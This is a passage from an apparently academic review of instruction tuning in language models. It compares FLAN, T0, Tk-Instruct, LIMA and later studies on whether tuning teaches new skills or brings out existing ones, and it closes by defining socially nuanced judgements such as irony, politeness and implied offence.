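Wei and colleagues next varied the number of task clusters used for tuning. They held out entailment, factual questions and commonsense reasoning, and tuned models on one to seven of the remaining clusters, starting with the cluster that had the most tasks. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose as they added clusters and had not levelled off at seven, but the sentiment cluster added very little. Because they tried only one order, the results don't show how the clusters rank by usefulness. The experiment also tested whether tuning on sentiment helps with entailment and factual questions, but not whether it helps with social tasks.

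FLAN also improved when each cluster had more datasets, with the held-out average rising by almost 10% from one dataset per cluster to four. Increasing the number of templates per dataset from one to ten had almost no effect, which surprised Wei and colleagues, who had written ten to stop the model from fitting one wording too closely. For T0, however, raising the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 improved the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets. Webson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their prompts were more varied than FLAN's.

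Instructions contributed to FLAN's gain beyond multi-task training, since versions tuned on bare inputs or dataset names scored lower overall. Across four held-out clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2. The model tuned on names averaged 47.0 when tested with names and 46.6 when tested with instructions, and the model tuned on bare inputs averaged 37.3. The difference was largest on factual questions, where FLAN scored 56.6 and the bare-input model scored 25.5. Names beat instructions only on entailment, by 60.2 to 56.2, largely because of the 56 questions in CommitmentBank.

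The effect of instruction tuning on held-out tasks depended on model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved the performance of the two largest and worsened that of the other three. The researchers suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

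### T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

The harm to small models did not show up elsewhere. T0, which has 11 billion parameters, matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, all except HellaSwag and Winogrande. It also improved on its base model, a version of T5, on all 11. Webson and colleagues gave both models identical prompts, which makes this a cleaner before-and-after test than FLAN's. A 3-billion-parameter version of T0 gained as well.

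"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" also reports GPT-3's accuracy on RTE, an entailment dataset, with the same ten prompts used for T0. The prompt that GPT-3's developers had published scored 58.8%. The other nine had a median of 53.0%, close to guessing. GPT-3's published zero-shot scores therefore probably reflect carefully chosen prompts, and a user who asked a question in their own words would have got worse results.

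Wang and colleagues tested on far more tasks, 119 in English from task types that they had kept out of training. They also made the models write out their answers instead of scoring a fixed list of options. The score is ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference answer:

| Method | Score on unseen English tasks |
|---|---|
| Copy the answer from a random worked example | 28.5 |
| T5, base model, 11 billion parameters | 30.2 |
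| T0, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, base model, 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct doubled the score of its base model, T5, and closed over 70% of the gap between T5 and the supervised baseline. But T5's score of 30.2 was very low, barely more than a program gets by copying an answer from the prompt. T0 had been tuned on dozens of datasets and still did hardly better than T5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a different style of prompt, but a general ability to follow instructions should work across prompt styles.

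These prompts contain two worked examples. In a smaller run with 3-billion-parameter models, the score was 54.3 with a definition and two examples, and 45.0 with the definition alone, which is the zero-shot setting. A model tuned on task names and tested on definitions scored 33.3, which agrees with FLAN's result on the value of instructions.

Performance on unseen tasks improved by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, but adding more examples of each task stopped helping beyond about 64.

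### Why small Flan-T5 models gained

Results from tuning on the Flan 2022 collection make the effect of model size more puzzling. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) lists scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard before and after this tuning. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than people, including two about sarcasm and humour. The MMLU prompts contain five worked examples and the BIG-Bench Hard prompts contain three, so these scores are few-shot.

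| Base model | MMLU before | MMLU after | BIG-Bench Hard before | BIG-Bench Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 80 million | 26.7 | 28.7 | 26.7 | 29.1 |
| T5, 780 million | 25.1 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 34.7 |
| T5, 3 billion | 25.3 | 50.3 | 27.4 | 40.2 |
| T5, 11 billion | 26.1 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 45.6 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 24.3 | 49.3 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 55.1 | 59.6 | 37.4 | 47.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 71.3 | 73.5 | 49.1 | 57.9 |

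On MMLU, models between 780 million and 11 billion parameters gained roughly 20 to 27 points, while the largest model gained about two. This is nearly the opposite of FLAN's pattern.

Webson and colleagues offered two reasons why T0 gained at a size where FLAN lost. T0's base model, T5, first learned to fill in missing words, which tends to be a more effective form of initial training, and T0's prompts were more varied. The first reason can't fully explain the difference, because PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version gained 25 points even though PaLM, like LaMDA-PT, learned only to continue text from left to right.

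The 2021 mixture was not harmful in itself either. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several mixtures and tested it on MMLU without examples. It scored 41.4 with the 2021 FLAN mixture and 50.3 with the 2022 collection, where guessing gives 25. They then removed parts of the 2022 method one at a time. The score fell to 41.7 without reversed templates, 45.4 without balancing between sources, and 47.3 without few-shot prompts in the training data. Training on worked examples evidently helps even when the test has none.

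Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models on sets ranging from 8 tasks to more than 1,800. Only the smallest model, with 80 million parameters, reached its best MMLU score before the full set. Since a 250-million-parameter model could still improve after hundreds of tasks, it also seems doubtful that 40 tasks would use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model.

The choice of tests may be part of the answer. The untuned small models were at chance on MMLU and could hardly get worse. FLAN's held-out average included commonsense tasks, on which a base model already does well and instructions add little. MMLU is also an easier test of generalization to unseen tasks. It is absent from the Flan 2022 collection, but the collection contains other multiple-choice exam questions, such as the science questions in ARC, so under FLAN's own rule MMLU would be an unseen dataset but not an unseen type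 of task. Settling the matter would require tuning an 8-billion-parameter left-to-right model on both mixtures and testing it on both sets of tasks. Until then, the safest reading is that the 2021 result reflects one recipe and one set of tests, and doesn't establish a minimum size for instruction tuning.

### Unseen dialogue tasks

Most of these tests use isolated sentences or exam questions. In *InstructDial*, Gupta, Jiao and colleagues (2022) studied conversation. They turned 59 dialogue datasets into 48 tasks with instructions and tuned two models on them, T0 with 3 billion parameters and the much smaller BART0. Both models had already received general instruction tuning, so the comparison measures what tuning on dialogue adds.

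They held out six tasks and removed related ones from the training mixture. The table below shows how BART0's accuracy changed on the four classification tasks. The last two columns are for versions that were also trained on examples of the test tasks.

| Unseen task | Before | After dialogue tuning | With 100 examples | With 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most relevant reply | 22.2 | 66.7 | 77.1 | 90.7 |
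| Choosing the answer to a question | 58.5 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 83.3 |
| Naming the relation between two speakers | 6.3 | 17.8 | 28.0 | 62.7 |
| Checking a reply against evidence | 33.7 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 77.4 |

Accuracy at choosing a relevant reply improved greatly, but accuracy at checking a reply against evidence stayed near one in three, the rate expected from guessing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "does not benefit all unseen test tasks", and they name relation classification as one of the failures.

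That task is the most social of the four, because the model has to infer from a conversation whether two people are, for example, siblings or colleagues. Tuning helped, nearly tripling BART0's accuracy to 17.8%, but the same model scored 45 points higher when it was trained on the task. T0's accuracy rose from 1.3% to only 6.4%. Gupta and colleagues note that nothing similar remained in the training mixture. The same is true of the evidence-checking task, which isn't social.

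In other trials, the models could not fill in a missing turn of a conversation or write a good response after someone had objected to an offensive remark, but they learned to do both from a few examples.

After dialogue tuning, the models also gave fewer answers outside the listed classes. The rate fell from 10% to 2.5% for BART0 and from 17.8% to 4.8% for T0. Some of the improvement in accuracy must come from this, since an answer that isn't on the list is always wrong.

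### Is the base model a fair comparison?

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model's score often doesn't reflect what it can do, although every before-and-after figure assumes that it does. The most likely text after a question may not be a correct answer. A textbook, for example, may follow a question with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. If a base model continues in that way and a scoring program records only the first letter, the program counts a reasoning error even though the output wasn't an attempt to answer. The gap between base and tuned models then reflects both ability at the task and the tendency to attempt it.

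Published scores show clear signs that some of the gain from tuning comes from answering in the accepted form. Zhou and colleagues also tuned mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Several scored 0.0 on BIG-Bench Hard before tuning, including the largest, which rose to 54.4. Many of the benchmark's tasks have only a few possible answers, so random guesses in the right form would have scored well above zero. Most of the first 25 points or so therefore probably came from giving an answer of the accepted kind. Likewise, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuning, which in that study included reinforcement learning, raised scores on a number of tasks from zero.

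FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, also had a handicap, though a milder one. Wei and colleagues tested it with prompts that GPT-3's developers had optimised for GPT-3, and did not adapt them.

Tests can also favour base models. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models thousands of short arguments such as "If Maria cooked, then Tom washed up. Maria cooked. Therefore". Most models usually gave the correct completion, "Tom washed up". But when the second sentence was "Tom washed up", they were just as likely to conclude that Maria had cooked, which doesn't follow. They were repeating whichever half of the first sentence had not yet been repeated. If the test had included only valid arguments, the models would have appeared to reason logically. A prompt that suits base models can also put tuned ones at a disadvantage. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges this about its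 own use of sentence completions for both kinds of model, and its follow-up gave 21 tuned models the same material as questions.

Base models sometimes outperform their instruction-tuned versions when given many tries at each problem. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 16 models given twenty tries per problem, with one right answer counted as a success. On school mathematics without worked examples, the tuned version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 33 points below its base model. But the comparison was uneven because the base models used a more elaborate method of generating answers. The choice of grading program also affected the results, in one case shrinking a gap from 10.8 points to 0.8. Counting any success in twenty tries is also a poor measure for tasks with two possible answers,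 because a model that guesses whether an email is rude will almost certainly be right at least once.

A better check is to give both models worked examples, which show the base model what kind of answer to give. Wei and colleagues also published the scores from this comparison. The gain in this table is the tuned model's score minus the base model's.

| Dataset | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, few-shot | Gain, few-shot | Gain, zero-shot |
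|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 39.0 | 44.2 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| MRPC | 64.0 | 67.5 | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 2.1 | 41.6 |
| IMDB | 83.3 | 94.8 | 11.5 | 17.2 |
| Sentiment140 | 63.3 | 68.7 | 5.4 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA | 55.1 | 57.2 | 2.1 | 36.6 |
| Story Cloze | 83.7 | 93.3 | 9.6 | 12.7 |
| French to English | 34.7 | 38.0 | 3.3 | 28.3 |
| WebNLG | 68.3 | 68.5 | 0.2 | 36.7 |

Across these nine datasets the average gain falls from 25 points to about 5. FLAN usually had more examples in its prompt than LaMDA-PT did, so even 5 points may be an overestimate. Chan and colleagues caution that a model given a few-shot prompt may copy the format of the examples or the mix of their labels without doing the task.

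The gain that remains when the prompt includes examples depends on the base model. With two examples, GPT-3 and InstructGPT differ by 7 points on Super-NaturalInstructions. With five, the largest PaLM gained 2 points on MMLU. With the same numbers of examples, the 11-billion-parameter T5 gained 32 points on Super-NaturalInstructions and 26 on MMLU. Either tuning taught the weaker model a good deal, or that model couldn't use the examples before tuning.

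The zero-shot gain is real for a user who types a request without examples, whatever the source of the gain. Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on base-model scores, because it compares tuned models only with each other. FLAN averaged 8 points more than the model tuned on dataset names, and models tuned on more kinds of task did better on new ones.

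## Whether instruction tuning teaches skills or brings out existing ones

Most of FLAN's zero-shot gain over its base model disappeared once both models received worked examples, so the base model could apparently already do much of what tuning seemed to teach it. If that holds in general, instruction tuning can improve judgements about rude emails only as far as the base model can already recognise rudeness.

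### Four parts of a gain

Suppose a base model labels 20% of emails correctly as "rude" or "polite", and its tuned version labels 75% correctly. The 55-point gain may combine several changes:

- **Form.** The base model often continues the email instead of giving a label, and the tuned model gives a label.
- **Task recognition.** The base model gives a label but judges something else, such as whether the email contains bad news.
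- **Existing knowledge.** The base model has learned from its training text that "finally" can carry a reproach, but a zero-shot prompt doesn't lead it to use this.
- **New skill.** The tuned model notices something that the base model would miss with any prompt.

A single before-and-after comparison can't separate these, but a series of conditions can. The accuracies below are invented for illustration.

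| Condition | Accuracy | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, free answer | 20% | |
| Base model, only the two labels allowed | 52% | Form |
| Base model, two labels and ten worked examples | 68% | Task recognition and existing knowledge |
| Tuned model, no examples | 75% | Possibly new skill |

To separate task recognition from existing knowledge, researchers can remove or falsify the task description while keeping the emails and labels unchanged. If the tuned model's score barely changes, the model was not relying on the description. The last seven points may reflect new skill, but a better prompt might have got more out of the base model. The evidence for new skill would be stronger if accuracy kept rising with more training on related tasks after the errors of form had gone.

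### Small training sets and familiar tokens

The view that tuning mostly brings out existing ability is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means fitting a base model to what its users want. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in base training, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this "a dominant perspective".

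If the hypothesis is right, a small training set should be enough. The LIMA team tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. They selected 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions and wrote the other 200. The set has about 750,000 tokens, so ten passes through it would come to 3% of the text in FLAN's tuning run.

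Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, using 16 times as many training examples did not improve answer quality, as graded by ChatGPT.

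LIMA's fine-tuning data contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test chats the model failed to follow the conversation within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are surely too few to teach conversation from scratch, so the model probably already had some of this ability.

They were also too few to show much about judgement. The training set had 13 examples of harmful or hostile requests, and the model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely. It did worse when the user's bad intention was implicit. For example, it recommended a sedative to a user who wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food.

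Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had the tuned version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about dogs, the base model would also have chosen the word "Chihuahua".

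Llama 2's tuning included reinforcement learning, but two models that had received only instruction tuning gave similar results. In all three comparisons, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three.

These percentages may understate the importance of tuning. The base model continues text that the tuned model has already begun, and a different opening can lead to a different answer. The differences were largest near the start. In a classification task, the answer may also be a single token. If tuning changes "polite" to "rude" and leaves a 50-word explanation mostly intact, about 98% of the tokens are the same even though the judgement has reversed.

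Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without tuning. They gave base models a general instruction and three fixed examples written in the style of a careful assistant. With this prompt, strong base models matched or surpassed their tuned versions on 1,000 varied requests.

### Following instructions without having seen any

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an even more minimal form of training in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on LIMA's answers without the requests. The model saw a recipe, for example, but not the request for it. A language-model judge then compared its answers to new requests with those of a model trained on both requests and answers. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

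| Change to the base model | Wins against the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on answers alone | 43.3% |
| Training only on school mathematics | 23.7% |
| Training only on poems | 22.9% |
| Training only on chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |

The three rules slowly raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words. They are the same for every request, so the base model must have already learned how to match an answer to a request. Training on answers alone worked just as well for OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its base training, so hidden instruction tuning is a less likely explanation.

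Hewitt and colleagues also tested the matching directly, by comparing the probability a model assigns to the right answer for a request with the probability it assigns to another request's answer. Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the right answer in 80.4% of cases before tuning and 77.4% after. This is an easy test, since an answer about tiramisu shares more words with a request for tiramisu than an answer about tax does. The result supports the claim that a base model can connect a request to a suitable kind of answer, but not that it can choose between "rude" and "polite".

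### Training on facts the base model gets wrong

Preference comparisons give little evidence of whether an answer is correct. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, instead used multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. They gave each base model worked examples and recorded its answers. They then made two training sets from the questions it got wrong, one with the correct answers and the other with the model's own wrong answers.

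The models trained on the wrong answers usually did better than those trained on the correct ones. Their average lead was 5.3 points on other questions from the same datasets, 9.8 points on exam questions in the same field, and 7.0 points on other fields. In the most striking case, the open model Mistral scored 50.1% on history exams after training on wrong history answers and 29.4% after training on correct ones. Both training sets contained the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result.

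Putting the missing facts into the training prompts recovered much of the lost accuracy, raising the average from 35.6% to 42.8%. The models could then be trained to answer from the prompt without also having to learn facts that conflicted with their earlier training.

Tuning on a mixture of correct answers and answers the model already favoured most often gave the best results, so tuning data should not be limited to the latter. Ren and colleagues found that a tuned model tended to score higher when its ranking of the options stayed close to the base model's, although the correlation was weak and not statistically significant for the smallest Llama 2 model.

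The experiment gives good evidence that instruction tuning is a poor way to add isolated facts, such as treaty dates, where learning one doesn't help with another. But practicing a skill on some cases can help with others. For example, learning to notice backhanded compliments might help a model interpret many emails.

### Altered instructions

If tuned models follow the meaning of instructions, removing information from the instructions during training should worsen their performance. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this by training a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions. They reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of possible labels and removed the definitions of free-text tasks altogether. These models did almost as well on unseen tasks as models trained with the full definitions.

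In a separate trial, the researchers kept the definitions but replaced the worked example in each training prompt with a misleading one, which had the right format but a wrong answer. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task and was a slight disadvantage with 200. Misleading examples in the test prompts did lower scores, so the models were using the examples they saw during testing.

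Kung and Peng also compared instruction tuning with random guessing. The base model gave a permitted label in only 27% of its answers to classification questions. After training on one example per task, it did so in 97%, and its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%. Guessing at random among the permitted labels scored 42.6%, so almost all of that 30-point gain came from learning to answer with a permitted label. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, and learning the format does not explain the difference of about nine points over guessing.

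Output format also explains part of T0's low accuracy on the same collection. T0 gave one of the permitted labels only 65% of the time. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, higher than a small Tk-Instruct model's 47.1%.

These results seem to conflict with FLAN's, where models tuned without instructions did worse on new tasks. Other clues in this experiment's prompts help to explain the difference. The prompts with shortened definitions also contained two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task. Some label lists, such as "rude" and "polite", also nearly gave the task away, though "yes" and "no" revealed nothing about it. The experiment therefore shows that models can do without a definition when they have other clues, not that they ignore definitions. Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned on more varied requests, lost nearly ten points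 on free-text tasks when its test prompts had no definition.

In a larger and more recent trial, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, 2025) damaged the instructions in about 123,000 training examples by deleting, shuffling, replacing or misspelling words. "Translate the sentence into French", for example, might become "Translate sentence French". The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 75.8% on MMLU before tuning, 78.1% after tuning on clean instructions and 78.6% after tuning on damaged ones. In a smaller run, they shuffled all the words of every instruction, and the model scored 62.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 60.9% for one tuned on intact instructions.

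That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model scored 65.8% without tuning. The test prompts contained worked examples with reasoning, so the model hardly needed tuning to identify the task. If tuning doesn't improve performance on a benchmark, that benchmark can't show which part of the tuning data produces the improvement seen elsewhere. Also, instructions with shuffled words still name the task in most cases.

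### Similar training tasks

A direct way to look for new skills is to compare a tuned model given no examples in its prompt with its base model given some. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, made this comparison for several models tuned on 37 of FLAN's datasets. The table gives some of their results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, averaged over three training runs.

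| Test task | Relation to the tuning data | Guessing | Base model with examples | Tuned model without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | Included | 33 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Included | 50 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| QNLI (entailment) | Related | 50 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| Story Cloze (choosing an ending) | Related | 50 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | Unrelated | 33 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
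| Strange Stories (people's motives) | Unrelated | 50 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Unrelated | 14 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

The scores of instruction-tuned models and prompted base models rose and fell together across tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning doesn't give a model fundamentally new capabilities, and that the model's base training limits what it can do. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because the two sets of scores would also be perfectly correlated if tuning added 20 points of real skill on every task.

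On the six tasks unrelated to the tuning data, the tuned model averaged about 3 points less than the prompted base model, so there is no sign of new skill on those tasks. It averaged about 5 points more on three related tasks and about 26 points more on four tasks from the tuning data. This pattern would be expected if tuning adds skill that carries over to similar tasks, but less so as tasks become less similar.

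On QNLI, the base model was still near chance when given worked examples, but the tuned model scored 10 points higher after training on other entailment datasets. Either tuning taught the model some skill at entailment, or the worked examples failed to bring out a skill the base model already had.

In a controlled version of the experiment, Bigoulaeva and colleagues took two entailment tests and tuned separate models on mixtures containing the test task itself, a related entailment task, other kinds of comprehension task, or only tasks that call for written text. Scores tended to be higher the closer the mixture was to the test, but with only two tests the trend was not statistically significant. The broader pattern also did not appear in Mistral, partly because the model tended to print every option and mark its choice with an emoji, which interfered with the scoring.

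The results on the social tasks fit better with the view that instruction tuning brings out existing skills. Tuning without related tasks raised the Social IQa score to roughly what the base model achieved when given examples. On Strange Stories, the tuned model stayed at chance, which is about where the base model had scored with examples.

### Errors of form and errors of reasoning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that LIMA's evidence came from tasks where style matters most. They tuned one version of Llama 3 on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time. This suggests that preference comparisons, at least with a language model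 as judge, can favor a pleasant style over a correct answer.

They then tuned models on growing amounts of data for the task they were testing. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curves did not level off after a few hundred examples, though they should have if tuning taught only a format.

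Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. This experiment separates improvements in format from other improvements more cleanly than most others do.

The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned a new skill or got better at using one it already had. A model that reasons correctly in one attempt out of three may become more reliable with practice without learning any new step. The training and test problems also came from the same dataset, so the result concerns fine-tuning on a single task. LIMA's own data did little for mathematics, and the experiment gives no reason to think that a general mixture without mathematical problems would have done better.

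### How much information tuning adds

Part of the dispute is about words. Raghavendra and colleagues take the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best score. Its defenders may mean only that a few examples bring it most of the way. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace "superficial" with a quantity. For a task T and a target score δ, they define

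C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same length when the program may use a model with parameters θ

Without a base model, a program for school mathematics would presumably be huge, since it would have to contain English and arithmetic. It can be short if it has access to a model that already contains both. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many difficult tasks when it has access to a base model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra parameters, and all three can be compared by the program's length in bits.

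The base version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes. Without such a program, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues took Olmo 3 from the end of the first stage of its training, before its developers added instruction data, so the test avoids one common source of contamination. A 545-byte program is too small to teach a model mathematics, so it must have brought out something already in the model.

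The last few points required far more information. The model reached 78.4% with 151 kilobytes, the size of one image file, and much larger programs brought no substantial improvement. This partly reconciles the two sides, because a model can come close to its best performance with very little information and still need much more to reach it.

One of their results suggests that tuning can teach new skills. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored at most 58.4% on GSM8K with any of their programs, some of which trained it on similar problems. After its developers' full tuning, the same model scored 82.8%. That tuning included GSM8K's training problems, among much other data, so the 24-point gain does not measure zero-shot transfer, but it is hard to explain as a change of format. The shortest program cannot be computed in general, so the measured lengths are upper limits,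 and a better program for the base model might exist.

Tuning can also make existing knowledge less accessible. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares how models represent a text with the information available at the position where they answer. The representation of the text fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but in Gemma 3 and a reasoning version of Olmo 3, the information available at the answer position declined after tuning. A tuned model may therefore score low on something it represents as well as its base model does.

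### Tasks the base model does badly even with examples

The two accounts lead to different predictions about a task on which examples don't help. Suppose a base model is given ten worked examples and still labels emails as rude or polite with only 50% accuracy, which is chance, and no other prompt does better.

If tuning only brings out existing ability, general instruction tuning should make the model give one of the two labels but leave its accuracy at about 50%. Its zero-shot score might still rise from 20%, which would look like a large gain. More instruction data of any kind would add nothing, and progress would have to come from a better base model. This is too strong as a rule for all training, since Llama 2 went from 37% on SNLI with examples to 81% after tuning on that dataset.

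If tuning can also add skill, accuracy should rise above 50% when the training mixture contains related tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or judging the politeness of requests, even if it contains no emails. The gain should grow as the training tasks get closer to the test. QNLI is a modest example. InstructDial's model gained 45 points on relations between speakers when it was trained on that task, which shows how large the gain can be.

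Researchers can't tell the two accounts apart using a mixture without closely related tasks, such as FLAN's. They would have to tune the same base model twice, once with related social tasks and once without, and compare both versions' scores with the best score the base model can reach through prompting alone.

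## What makes a judgement socially nuanced, and why gains might fall short

To compare tuning with and without related social tasks, researchers have to decide which tasks count as social. They can't tell from a task's category name alone, as with "dialogue act recognition". *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), which groups tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, gives "detecting if a comment contains cursing" as an example of toxic-language detection. A program with a list of swear words could do that fairly well, but it couldn't tell whether the comment was an insult or a joke between friends.

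### A definition and its main kinds

A task is socially nuanced if its right answer depends on intention, relationship, audience or norms that the text does not state. *Socially Aware Language Technologies* (Yang, Hovy and colleagues, 2024) lists similar social factors that shape how people understand language: the speaker, the audience, their relationship, the context, the norms and the purpose of the communication.

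A rough test of whether a judgement is socially nuanced is to keep the words the same and change who says them, to whom, or why. This can change the answer about "Thanks for finally getting back to me" but not the one about the committee's vote. Many datasets contain both kinds of example, so their social nuance is a matter of degree.

The table gives an example of each main kind. The remark about gloves comes from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), and the father's remark comes from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022).

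| Kind | Example | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Implied meaning | "Did you leave fingerprints?" "I wore gloves." | The answer is no |
| Tone: irony | A father, to children fighting in the car: "Oh, it is so pleasant here." | He is tired of the fighting |
| Tone: politeness | A manager, at six o'clock: "Could you send the figures tonight?" | Whether the employee is free to refuse |
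| Tone: condescension | "Well done for working that out," to a senior engineer | The speaker expected less of her |
| Implied offence | "Your English is excellent," to a colleague born in London | The speaker took him for a foreigner |
| Emotion and empathy | "No, you go without me. I'm fine." | The speaker may be hurt, and what reply would help |
| Other people's beliefs | Tom leaves a cake in the cupboard. While he is out, Ana moves it to the fridge. | Tom will look in the cupboard |
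| Norms | Someone laughs at a job interview | How appropriate most people would find it |

Linguists call the reply about gloves an implicature because it conveys more than its literal meaning. The cake puzzle tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or feels. The puzzle doesn't fit the definition of a socially nuanced judgement well, since the text states who saw what and the answer is the same whoever Tom and Ana are. It belongs in the table because people also use theory of mind to work out intentions, but a model could solve many such puzzles and still miss sarcasm.

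### Four hard cases

The film review "The acting was wooden and the plot made no sense" is a matter of opinion, but it isn't socially nuanced, because it is negative whoever wrote it. Many benchmarks still count sentiment as social. In *The Skipped Beat*, Zhang, Doan and colleagues (2023) test what they call sociopragmatic meaning with 169 datasets in 64 languages, and 77 of the datasets are for sentiment analysis. The overall score is a plain average over datasets, so a model could improve it considerably by getting better at sentiment alone.

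Suppose a prompt says that an employee has just deleted a week's data, and that the manager said "Nice work." The task is socially nuanced because the reader has to infer the sarcasm, and most people could do it because the prompt mentions the failure. Without the failure, nobody could tell whether the manager was being sarcastic. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of removing context from multiple-choice questions about short stories. They compared how accurately people and three language models answered with and without the stories, keeping the remarks and questions in both cases. For both people and models, accuracy fell most on irony, followed by white lies and evasive replies. It fell less on metaphors and indirect requests, perhaps because some requests, such as "I am getting cold", are so conventional that they need little context. A sarcasm test made of isolated posts may therefore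 measure guesswork as well as judgement.

An in-group joke is a more extreme case. "Keep Dave away from the barbecue" looks unkind to anyone who doesn't know that Dave set fire to a hedge last summer and tells the story himself. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022), a survey of research on language in context, describes how people rely on common ground, the knowledge they assume they share with their listener. The joke clearly meets the definition, but it is a poor test of a model because no general training could supply the story of the hedge, so the prompt has to include it.

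By contrast, a model can answer an etiquette question such as "Do people take off their shoes before entering a Japanese home?" by recalling a fact, as it would to name a capital city, because the answer is simply the norm. Deciding whether to say something to an elderly guest who has kept her shoes on would take social judgement.

### Cultural facts, common sense and social judgement

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) distinguishes knowing how to respond differently to different cultures from knowing when it is appropriate to do so. The two questions about shoes differ in the same way. A model may know a custom and still apply it to someone who would find that patronising.

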